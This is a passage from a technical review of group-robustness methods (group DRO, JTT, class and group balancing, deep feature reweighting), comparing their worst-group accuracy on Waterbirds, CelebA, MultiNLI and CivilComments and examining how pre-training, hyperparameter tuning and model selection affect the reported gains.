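Piratla and colleagues also found that group DRO did worse than ERM in four of five comparisons on WILDS, a collection of datasets from real applications. This is weaker evidence of harm because three of those four comparisons tested the models outside their training groups, where group DRO offers no guarantee, and most of the differences were within about one standard deviation.

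Agarwal and Zhang (2022) quantify the harm with a small example in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. A model has to predict the same value for two groups. In the first group, the outcome is always 0.1. In the second, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best possible prediction, 0.5, has an expected squared error of 0.25. Only two predictions are available to the model.

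| | Loss, constant group | Loss, random group | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Predict 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO selects 0.6 because its worst group loss is lower. This choice lowers the random group's loss by 0.03 but raises the constant group's by 0.21. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the worst regret instead, where regret is a group's loss minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves on that group. This subtracts the loss that no available model can avoid, and the selection changes to 0.3.

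Regret has its own weakness, as their second example shows. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, and another has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. If a third model has zero loss on the first group but is useless on the second, minimising the worst regret selects the first model, even though its loss is 0.5 higher on the second group and only slightly lower on the first. Group DRO selects the second model, which is the better choice here.

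Experiments follow the same pattern. On CelebA, the regret-based method in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) did slightly worse than group DRO on the original data but better once the groups had different amounts of noise. Individual outliers cause a similar problem for related methods that look for high-loss examples without group labels. In *DORO* (2021), Zhai, Dan and colleagues identified these outliers as one cause of such methods' poor and unstable results.

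Using regret requires an estimate of the lowest achievable loss in each group, and this estimate is unreliable for small groups. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, trained a regret-based method on medical data in which groups of patients had undergone different tests. Some tests predict the outcome less well than others, so the lowest achievable loss differs even between otherwise similar patients. On a US health survey where the groups' estimated lowest losses were similar, plain group DRO on the shared features had the better worst-group loss, 0.523 against 0.548. When the researchers gave each group separate features, so that the lowest achievable losses differed more, their method reached 0.590 and the best competing method 0.622, though the models also differed in design.

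On heart-disease data from four hospitals, with separate features for each hospital, their method had a higher worst-group regret than the methods it was compared with, at 0.219 against 0.178 to 0.201. The likely reason is the smallest hospital, which had only 123 patients. Its lowest achievable loss was estimated at 0.237, but a safety margin for the small sample cut this to 0.027, so nearly all of the hospital's unavoidable loss counted as room for improvement.

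## The direct comparison: the same tasks from scratch and from pre-trained weights

Unlike Sagawa and colleagues, Kulkarni and colleagues trained the same networks on the same tasks both from scratch and from pre-trained weights. They based their claim that the gains shrink with pre-training on this comparison. On Waterbirds, JTT beat ERM in worst-group accuracy by 39.8 points from scratch, but by only 0.5 points after pre-training. However, this result is for JTT rather than group DRO, and the networks trained from scratch had hardly learned to recognise birds.

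### The set-up

The comparison was a side experiment in Kulkarni and colleagues' study of multitask learning, which trains one network on two tasks at once. Their method trains the network to classify images or sentences and also to fill in hidden parts of them, as it did in pre-training. A penalty on the size of the network's final features encourages it to use the same features for both tasks. They reason that filling in hidden parts favours features that vary a lot, and that core features often vary more than spurious ones. This only works if the network is reasonably good at the second task, and a network that starts with random weights can't learn to complete pictures from the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. They therefore also ran their method from scratch, with ERM and JTT for comparison.

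The comparison used ViT-base, a vision transformer that processes an image as a grid of small patches, for Waterbirds. For CivilComments it used BERT-base and a sample of about 5% of the data: 13,770 comments for training, 2,039 for validation and 4,866 for testing. Each network started from either random or pre-trained weights, and each result is an average over five random seeds. Models were selected both by worst-group accuracy and by average accuracy on the validation data.

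Despite this design, tuning was not fully even. The learning rates in the search (0.001 and 0.0001 for ViT, 0.0001 and 0.00001 for BERT) are fine-tuning rates, and networks with random weights may need different ones. To save compute, Kulkarni and colleagues also used ERM's best learning rate for JTT, which may have reduced JTT's performance.

### Results with group labels on the validation data

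With models selected by worst-group accuracy, the results were as follows. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over the five seeds.

| | Starting point | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, JTT | Worst-group gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | From scratch | 10.1% ± 2.9 | 49.9% ± 4.0 | 39.8 |
| Waterbirds | Pre-trained | 85.4% ± 1.4 | 85.9% ± 2.5 | 0.5 |
| CivilComments sample | From scratch | 54.0% ± 3.7 | 58.7% ± 1.3 | 4.7 |
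| CivilComments sample | Pre-trained | 67.4% ± 2.1 | 68.0% ± 1.8 | 0.6 |

Pre-training raised the accuracy of both methods. The gap on Waterbirds closed because ERM's accuracy rose by 75.3 points and JTT's by only 36.0. On the comments, ERM's rose by 13.4 points and JTT's by 9.3.

Five seeds are enough to establish the drop on Waterbirds, where the from-scratch gain has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The evidence from the comments is weaker. The gain there fell by 4.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.1, so chance could account for much of the change. The two small gains after pre-training do not prove that JTT had no effect, because each has a standard error of about 1.3 points and the true gain could be up to 3 points.

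Kulkarni and colleagues concluded that their method depends on pre-training. This is true relative to JTT, since on Waterbirds their method reached 12.0% from scratch, compared with JTT's 49.9%, and 87.5% after pre-training, slightly ahead of JTT. But it beat ERM by about two points in all four settings in the table (1.9 and 2.1 on Waterbirds, 2.2 and 2.0 on the comments). Its lead over ERM grew with pre-training only when they selected models by average accuracy.

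### Networks at chance level

On Waterbirds, models trained from scratch had an average accuracy of 53% to 67% across all methods and both selection rules, below the roughly 77% that labelling every picture "landbird" would score. With pre-training, average accuracy was 94% to 96%.

ERM's 10.1% accuracy on the worst group is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the network had apparently learned a misleading cue. On the evenly balanced test set, a classifier that used only the background would score 50% on average and 0% on its worst group. ERM's average of 53.3% is close to that classifier's average.

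JTT's 49.9% is about what random guessing would achieve. Its average accuracy was only 56.2%, so it can't have done much better on the other groups. JTT seems to have stopped the network from relying on the background without teaching it to recognise birds. The 39.8-point gain is therefore the difference between a network misled by the background and one that is close to guessing, and neither would be useful as a bird classifier.

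The comments are a better test because both from-scratch networks scored above 50% on their worst group, which they couldn't have done by guessing or by always giving the same answer. But the from-scratch gain on this dataset was only 4.7 points, so it had much less room to shrink. The test set also has only 4,866 comments split among 16 groups, so the smallest groups contain few comments and the lowest of the 16 accuracies is noisy.

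### Results without group labels

Selecting models by average accuracy gave lower worst-group accuracy everywhere, and in most cases the results varied more between seeds.

| | Starting point | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, JTT | Worst-group gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | From scratch | 4.5% ± 1.6 | 10.8% ± 12.2 | 6.3 |
| Waterbirds | Pre-trained | 80.1% ± 4.6 | 82.1% ± 1.2 | 2.0 |
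| CivilComments sample | From scratch | 31.1% ± 7.2 | 34.9% ± 8.9 | 3.8 |
| CivilComments sample | Pre-trained | 51.6% ± 5.6 | 52.5% ± 5.2 | 0.9 |

The gains are again smaller after pre-training, but none of the four is much larger than its standard error. From scratch on Waterbirds, JTT's standard deviation exceeds its mean, and since accuracy can't be negative, at least one of the five runs must have done far better than the others. These results don't establish that there was a gain, so they can't show that one shrank.

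These comparisons show how much worst-group accuracy depends on model selection. With a pre-trained BERT, selecting by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on the comments by 15.8 points and lowered its average accuracy by 2.5. Replacing ERM with JTT then added 0.6 points. JTT's large from-scratch gain on Waterbirds also needed group labels on the validation data. Its accuracy was 49.9% with them and 10.8% without them. Liu and colleagues had already found that JTT depends on model selection with a pre-trained ResNet-50. When they tuned it for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

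### JTT as a stand-in for group DRO

Kulkarni and colleagues chose JTT to represent DRO because they were studying settings with few or no group labels. They reported group DRO's accuracy only for pre-trained models, as an upper bound for methods without those labels. Only the Waterbirds results came from their own runs.

| Waterbirds, worst group | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.1% | 85.4% |
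| JTT | 49.9% | 85.9% |
| Group DRO | not reported | 93.9% |

With pre-training, group DRO beat ERM by 8.5 points, about twelve times the standard error, and removed 58% of the errors that ERM made on its worst group. This shows that there was still room for improvement after pre-training, though JTT did not achieve it. In figures that Kulkarni and colleagues took from Idrissi and colleagues, group DRO with a pre-trained BERT beat ERM by 8.6 points on the full CivilComments dataset and by 10.4 points on the full MultiNLI dataset. Even JTT beat ERM by 6.5 points on the full CivilComments dataset, more than its from-scratch gain on the sample.

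The study has no from-scratch result for group DRO, so it can't show whether the method's gain shrank with pre-training, or by how much. The gain probably did shrink on Waterbirds. Group DRO would need a worst-group accuracy of only 18.6% from scratch to match its 8.5-point gain after pre-training, and guessing would score 50%. A network that memorised its training images might still fall short of 18.6%, though. A large gain from scratch would also mostly reflect how badly ERM did there.

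Unlike group DRO, JTT has to find the neglected examples through its first model's mistakes, which may also cause it to lose its advantage. In Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, those mistakes included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. When Liu and colleagues swapped each misclassified image for a random one from the same group, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the mistakes evidently work as rough group labels.

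A better first model makes fewer mistakes, so it supplies fewer of these labels. Suppose the first model misclassifies waterbirds on land in training as often as ERM misclassified its worst group in testing. JTT would then find about 50 of the 56 images when training from scratch, but only about 8 with the pre-trained ViT. The real numbers will differ because JTT trains its first model only briefly. Group DRO is given the labels of all 56 images in both cases.

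### Earlier gains with pre-trained models

JTT's best-known gains came from pre-trained networks. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it beat ERM by 14.1 points on Waterbirds, 33.9 on CelebA, 4.7 on MultiNLI and 11.9 on CivilComments, so pre-training does not always make JTT's gain disappear.

On Waterbirds, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% with Liu and colleagues' pre-trained ResNet-50 and 85.9% with the pre-trained ViT. ERM reached 72.6% with the ResNet-50 and 85.4% with the ViT. JTT's gain over ERM was therefore 14.1 points with the ResNet-50 but only 0.5 points with the ViT, almost entirely because ERM did better with the ViT. Both networks were pre-trained, but the two studies used different architectures, pre-training and tuning, any of which could have made ERM stronger.

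Kulkarni and colleagues' statement that most earlier DRO results came from training from scratch is also hard to reconcile with common practice. *BARACK* (2022), a study of group robustness when few group labels are available, calls starting from ImageNet weights "the standard approach" on Waterbirds and CelebA and cites four earlier studies that did so. The workshop version of the multitask study, *Multi-Task Learning with Self-Supervised Objectives can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* by Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, contains the same from-scratch results but draws no conclusion from them about earlier DRO work. It recommends only that people use the multitask method when fine-tuning pre-trained models.

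The warning still holds in a narrower form. Someone who fine-tunes a strong pre-trained model without group labels on the training data should not expect JTT to beat a well-selected ERM model by the margins reported in Liu and colleagues' paper.

### Group DRO from stronger and weaker pre-trained weights

*BARACK* also includes a comparison involving group DRO itself, but it varies the kind of pre-training and has no from-scratch runs on the same tasks. One set of models started from a ResNet-50 trained to classify labelled ImageNet photographs. The other started from RotNet, which was trained without labels to predict how far each ImageNet picture had been rotated. RotNet is generally the weaker starting point.

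Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, the study used a task of classifying small photographs as animals or vehicles. The ten groups are types of animal and vehicle, and the training set includes only 5% of the aeroplane images.

| | Pre-training | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Worst-group gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Labelled photographs | 60.6% | 90.9% | 30.3 |
| Waterbirds | Rotation | 38.4% | 79.6% | 41.2 |
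| CelebA | Labelled photographs | 39.7% | 89.3% | 49.6 |
| CelebA | Rotation | 39.3% | 82.6% | 43.3 |
| Animals and vehicles | Labelled photographs | 88.4% | 97.0% | 8.6 |
| Animals and vehicles | Rotation | 79.3% | 93.6% | 14.3 |

On Waterbirds and on animals and vehicles, stronger pre-training went with a smaller gain for group DRO over ERM, as the claim predicts. Both methods improved, but ERM improved more. On CelebA the gain grew, because ERM's worst-group accuracy was about the same with either kind of pre-training, while group DRO's was 6.7 points higher with the stronger kind.

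*BARACK* used full group labels to select models for group DRO but not for ERM, which probably inflated every gain in the table. This applies to both kinds of pre-training, so it matters less for comparisons between them.

Changes to fine-tuning can shift the gain as much as changes to pre-training. Adding random crops, flips and small rotations to the images used to fine-tune the RotNet models raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.4% to 56.0% and group DRO's from 79.6% to 85.1%. The gain fell from 41.2 to 29.1 points, slightly below the 30.3 points with the stronger weights and no such augmentation. On CelebA, the same change left ERM at 39.3% and raised group DRO to 89.8%, so the gain increased to 50.5 points.

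*BARACK* trained a model from scratch on one task, and group DRO's gain was small. A small network classified handwritten digits as below five or not, with 95% of the eights missing from its training data. Accuracy on the worst digit was 93.4% with ERM and 98.6% with group DRO, a gain of 5.2 points. The task has no misleading background, and group DRO could have gained at most 6.6 points over ERM.

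## Tuned baselines and balanced data on the same pre-trained models

Group DRO's gains can be small for reasons other than pre-training. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group gain of 27.7 points over ERM on Waterbirds, using a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. A year later, Idrissi and colleagues tuned every method more thoroughly and measured a gain of 1.6 points with the same kind of pre-trained network. Most of the difference came from ERM, whose worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 85.5%.

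### Fifty settings for every method

Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and a BERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, mainly learning rate, weight decay (which has the same role as the $\ell_2$ penalty) and batch size. They trained a model with each combination five times, for up to 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the text datasets. They kept the combination and stopping epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, so even ERM benefited from group labels during model selection.

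Besides balancing the groups, they tried balancing only the classes, which requires no group labels during training. The table gives worst-group test accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over the five runs.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
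| Reweighting by class | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Subsampling by class | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
| Reweighting by group | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling by group | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

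Group DRO beat ERM by 1.6 points on Waterbirds, 7.2 on CelebA, 10.4 on MultiNLI and 8.6 on CivilComments. The Waterbirds gain is about the size of its standard error, while the other three are at least four times theirs. Tuning therefore removed most of group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds but left a substantial one on the other three datasets.

On the three datasets other than MultiNLI, balancing the groups before training did as well as adjusting their weights during training. ERM averaged 75.5%, group DRO and reweighting by group both averaged 81.3%, and subsampling by group averaged 82.2%. Group DRO's lead over the balancing methods comes entirely from MultiNLI. The spurious feature is rare in that dataset, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing is too drastic there.

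The standard deviations leave out chance variation from the hyperparameter search. MultiNLI's three classes are almost equal in size, so subsampling by class removes only 309 of 206,175 examples and is practically the same as ERM, yet it scored 2.7 points lower. If two nearly identical procedures can differ by that much, a 1.6-point gap on Waterbirds is no evidence that group DRO is better there.

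The same search also cut JTT's advantage over ERM to 0.1 points on Waterbirds and left it 4.1 points behind on CelebA, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported large gains on both. JTT's Waterbirds gain was similarly small with the pre-trained vision transformer of Kulkarni and colleagues. ERM did as well with the tuned ResNet-50 as with that transformer, so a strong ERM baseline doesn't require a newer network. Tuning weakens any contrast between JTT's small gain after pre-training and the larger ones in earlier papers, though it doesn't account for JTT's large gain from scratch.

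### From 27.7 points to 1.6

Group DRO's gain over ERM on Waterbirds shrank by 26.1 points between the two studies. ERM improved by 21.8 points, and group DRO's accuracy fell by 4.3 points, from 91.4% to 87.1%.

Both studies chose the hyperparameters and the stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy, so the selection rule alone can't explain the change. But the later study had far more models to choose from.

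| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tried for ERM | 3 fixed pairs of penalty and learning rate | 50 random combinations |
| Batch size | 128 | 2 to 128 |
| Maximum epochs | 300 | 360 |
| Candidate models, at one per epoch | 900 | 18,000 |
| Adjustment for group size in group DRO | 6 strengths, at one penalty | None listed |

Batch size is the most likely reason for ERM's improvement on Waterbirds. ERM's five best settings all used batches of 2 to 8 images, while their weight decay varied widely. The best one used four images per batch and a learning rate of 0.0001, and stopped after about 257 epochs, or roughly 309,000 updates. The 2020 study used batches of 128, so its full 300 epochs came to about 11,000 updates. Small batches also make each gradient noisier, which can act as regularisation. But neither study varied batch size alone,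 so this explanation remains an inference.

That explanation does not hold on CelebA, where ERM improved even more, from 47.8% to 79.7%. The five best ERM settings all used batches of 128 and a weight decay of 0.1. Sagawa and colleagues had used the same batch size and weight decay in their strong-penalty run, in which ERM reached only 37.8%, but their learning rate was 0.00001, a tenth of the rate in the later study's best ERM run. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, which puts the sampling error at about three points, far too little to explain a rise of 32.

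A simpler explanation for group DRO's decline on Waterbirds may be that its best run in the later study apparently left out the adjustment for group size. That run used the same penalty and learning rate as the strong-penalty run of 2020, which reached 84.6% without the adjustment and 90.5% with it. The later run reached 87.1%, between the two.

Group DRO's results on Waterbirds also varied more between runs than those of any other method. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* describes the same weakness.

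According to that 2026 paper, group DRO is highly sensitive to random initialisation and to noisy examples from small groups early in training. Its method keeps the group weights equal for the first few epochs to counter this.

However, group DRO depends less on finding the right hyperparameters. On Waterbirds, the weakest of its five best settings reached 86.4%, compared with 79.4% for ERM's, a gap of 7.0 points instead of the 1.6 in the main table. On CelebA, the gap is 11.3 points instead of 7.2. Someone who can do only a few training runs may therefore see a larger gain than the main table shows.

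### The value of group labels on validation data

Idrissi and colleagues repeated the selection in two other ways. First they chose models by average validation accuracy, as someone without group labels would have to. Then they used the group labels again but considered only models with weak regularisation (a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping). The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

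| | Full selection with group labels | Selection by average accuracy | Weak regularisation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% |
| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% | 64.2% |
| Reweighting by class | 76.2% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Reweighting by group | 78.4% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| Subsampling by group | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% |

Without group labels on the validation data, ERM lost 15.6 points and group DRO lost 14.9, so the gap between them grew only from 7.0 to 7.7 points. The selection rule therefore mattered about twice as much as the choice between ERM and group DRO.

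Group labels therefore help more on the validation data than on the training data. ERM with labels only for validation averaged 73.5%, while group DRO with labels only for training averaged 65.6%. Labelling the validation data also takes less work. Waterbirds, for example, has 1,199 validation images and 4,795 training images. Group DRO normally uses both sets of labels, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) counts as a disadvantage compared with DFR.

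Researchers still rely on group labels for validation even when they test methods meant to work without them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy for every method. This treats the methods equally, but the accuracies are higher than a user without group labels should expect.

### Why subsampling holds up over long training

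With weak regularisation, subsampling by group lost only 1.5 points, while reweighting by group lost 12.0 and group DRO 10.3. Reweighting and group DRO often peaked early and then declined, but subsampling stayed fairly level, most clearly on Waterbirds.

The difference is how often the network trains on each image. Under reweighting, an epoch on Waterbirds samples each group about 1,200 times, so each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 21 times per epoch and each landbird on land about once every three epochs. The network can memorise the 56 images and keep using the background to classify the rest.

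Subsampling leaves 56 images in each group, and the network sees every image equally often. Half the waterbirds and half the landbirds are now on land, so the background no longer helps to predict the label. A network that used it would have to memorise half the training set. Longer training does not change this, because the data no longer contain the misleading pattern.

Idrissi and colleagues illustrated this with a linear classifier whose inputs were a core feature, a spurious feature with four times the scale, and 1,200 noise features. ERM used the spurious feature for most examples and the noise features to memorise the exceptions. After subsampling, the classifier relied on the core feature. Reweighting also worked, but only if training stopped at the right moment.

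They suggest that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling, because a short run draws only some of the examples in the large groups. If a group has $N$ examples, the expected share that appears at least once in $k$ random draws is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^k$$

On Waterbirds, the best reweighted model stopped after three epochs, by which time it would have seen about 64% of the landbirds on land. The comparison is less convincing on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues report a share of 44% after three epochs, but the formula gives about 83% if each epoch draws as many examples as the training set contains. Their list of best settings also shows this model stopping after 6.2 epochs, when the share would be about 97%.

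Subsampling also had the shortest median time per epoch, at 5 minutes, compared with 33 for reweighting by group, 39 for both ERM and group DRO, and 74 for JTT. However, each epoch contains far fewer images after subsampling, and the method may need more epochs. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled model stopped after 175 epochs of 224 images (about 39,000 in total), and the best group DRO model stopped after 6 epochs of 4,795 images (about 29,000). Subsampling does save time when a search runs every setting for the same number of epochs.

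Pre-training is probably why 224 images are enough for 89.1% worst-group accuracy. It may therefore shrink group DRO's advantage over subsampling, even where group DRO still outperforms ERM.

### Class balancing and model size

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, examined class balancing under more ordinary conditions. They used standard hyperparameters without tuning them and trained the networks nearly to convergence, without early stopping. Their main models were BERT and ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image network pre-trained on ImageNet. They did not test group DRO.

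On CelebA and CivilComments, reweighting by class raised worst-group accuracy at first, but the gain then collapsed and the models ended up no better than without balancing. Giving small classes more weight in the loss had the same result. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the smallest group within the smaller class, such as blond men. Idrissi and colleagues had found that reweighting by class worked well on the same datasets, but they used group labels to choose when to stop training.

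Whether subsampling by class helps depends on which classes contain the small groups. On Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1, so equalising the classes cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Shrinking this already rare group can explain why the method did worse than ERM in the earlier study. On CelebA, the rare group belongs to the smaller class, so all 1,387 blond men remain and their share of the data roughly triples.

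As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues discarded only part of the larger class and reweighted what was left. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%, with a class ratio of 2 to 1 after discarding) and on CivilComments (77.6% over four broad groups, with a ratio of 3 to 1). Plain subsampling was best on CelebA, at 74.1%.

LaBonte and colleagues could identify the best ways of balancing the data without group labels by choosing the option with the highest accuracy on its worst class. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also uses worst-class accuracy when group labels are missing. The evidence for this selection method is narrow, though, because LaBonte and colleagues compared only a few options, which is much easier than choosing among thousands of combinations of hyperparameters and epochs.

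Balancing also changed the effect of model size. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 million to 87.7 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT. With suitable class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, increasing model size had little effect on worst-group accuracy or lowered it, most of all on CivilComments.

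This differs from the finding in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that larger reweighted networks did worse. Pre-training may be part of the reason, since LaBonte and colleagues note that earlier research mostly trained small models from scratch or fitted only a linear layer. But the studies also balanced the data differently, and in some of the newer experiments, balancing alone changed the trend. With ResNets on Waterbirds, increasing the model size helped much more once the classes were balanced. On CelebA, balancing raised the accuracy of ResNets of every size but did not change the trend.

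### The gap in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still report very large gains for group DRO over ERM with pre-trained networks. Two examples are *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) and *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Both use a ResNet-50 for images, and *ProME* also uses BERT for comments.

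| | Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Worst-group gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | Waterbirds | 62.6% | 90.6% | 28.0 |
| Jo and colleagues | CelebA | 47.7% | 89.3% | 41.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 16.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 42.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.0% | 14.4 |

Both papers took these figures from earlier publications, so they do not show that the gap has reopened. Jo and colleagues selected their own models by worst-group validation accuracy, but the ERM figures they report are close to those of 2020 and far below the tuned ones. Wang and colleagues list ERM as having no group labels and group DRO as having them for both training and validation, so their gains combine the effects of the training method and model selection. Replacing their ERM figures with the tuned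 results from Idrissi and colleagues would reduce the gains to 5.9, 9.2 and 8.7 points. This calculation mixes studies, but it better indicates how much group DRO improves on a well-selected ERM model.

Jo and colleagues' new method extends group DRO to cases where the training examples misrepresent their own group. It shifts each example's features in the direction that raises the loss, within a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and applies group DRO to the resulting losses. The radius for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land. On the original datasets, the method is only 0.2 points ahead of group DRO on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. In a harder version of CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in the training set but all wore them in the test set. Worst-group accuracy there was 59.8% for group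 DRO and 72.1% for the new method.

Jo and colleagues also corrected a known error in Waterbirds, where three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds. Group DRO reached 94.1% on the corrected data, 3.5 points above the published figure for the original. They did not report ERM on the corrected data, so how the correction affects group DRO's gain over ERM is unknown. But the labelling errors seem to change the score by more than the 1.6 points between tuned ERM and group DRO.

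Wang and colleagues developed a method that uses no group labels while training the network. It divides the training examples into two halves by how strongly the network's features support the correct class, and penalises differences in loss between the halves. It then refits the last layer on group-balanced validation data and selects the network that does best after refitting. Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, above the published group DRO results on all three. Much of this seems to come from the refitting, since four variants of the training stage differed by 12.2 points on Waterbirds before refitting and by only 1.25 points afterwards.

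## Retraining only the last layer of a pre-trained model

Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network trained with ERM, whereas balancing the data and tuning ERM both change how the whole network trains. On Waterbirds, with a pre-trained ResNet-50, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, about the same as Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO. The network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Pre-training may therefore matter because it supplies features that group DRO, or any rival method, only has to weight correctly.

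### Deep feature reweighting, step by step

DFR, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, has five steps:

1. Train the network with ERM on the ordinary training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, run held-out examples through the rest of the network and record their features. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image. Rescale each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
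3. Build a group-balanced set by keeping all of the smallest held-out group and drawing equally many examples from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so this gives 4 × 133 = 532 images.
4. Fit a new last layer on the balanced set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random draws and average the coefficients.

With two classes labelled $y_i = \pm 1$ and features $\phi(x_i)$, step 4 is a logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients $w$:

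$$\min_{w,b} \; \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot \phi(x_i) + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

With the features fixed, the fit takes little computing time. The $\ell_1$ penalty adds up the absolute values of the coefficients and pushes many of them to exactly zero. This matters because the regression has far more features than images. Adding the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.0% to 88.3% on CelebA. Its strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune. Half of the validation data is used to fit the layer with each candidate value, and the other half to compare the results. The final fit uses all of the validation data.

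A toy network with two features shows why retraining the last layer can be enough. Let the bird feature be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background feature +1 for water and −1 for land. If ERM learns a coefficient of 1 for the bird and 2 for the background, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified as a landbird. In the balanced set, half of each class appears on each background, so the background doesn't help predict the label and retraining shrinks its coefficient towards zero. If the new coefficients are 2 for the bird and 0 for the background, the same waterbird scores +2 and is classified correctly.

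Real networks trained on Waterbirds behave much like this. Their score for an image was roughly the sum of their scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested ERM networks on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. For a network trained with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. Training on grey backgrounds from the start was only slightly better, at 95.5%.

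### The labelled data that DFR needs

Across the four benchmarks, DFR did about as well as the published results for group DRO, except on MultiNLI, where it was three points behind.

| | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ERM | Average: DFR | Average: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
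| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

The ERM networks here were not tuned for the worst group, so the table overstates how much DFR adds. DFR beats the tuned ERM results of Idrissi and colleagues by 7 to 9 points on each dataset. These results come from different studies, but both procedures use group labels only on the validation data. If those labels exist, using them to fit the last layer seems better than using them only for tuning, as Kirichenko and colleagues argue.

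DFR also trains on data that group DRO does not. Group DRO learns from the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set and uses the validation images only for model selection, while DFR fits its last layer on another 133 waterbirds on land from the validation set. To see how much this extra data matters, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the training set instead.

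| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR on held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
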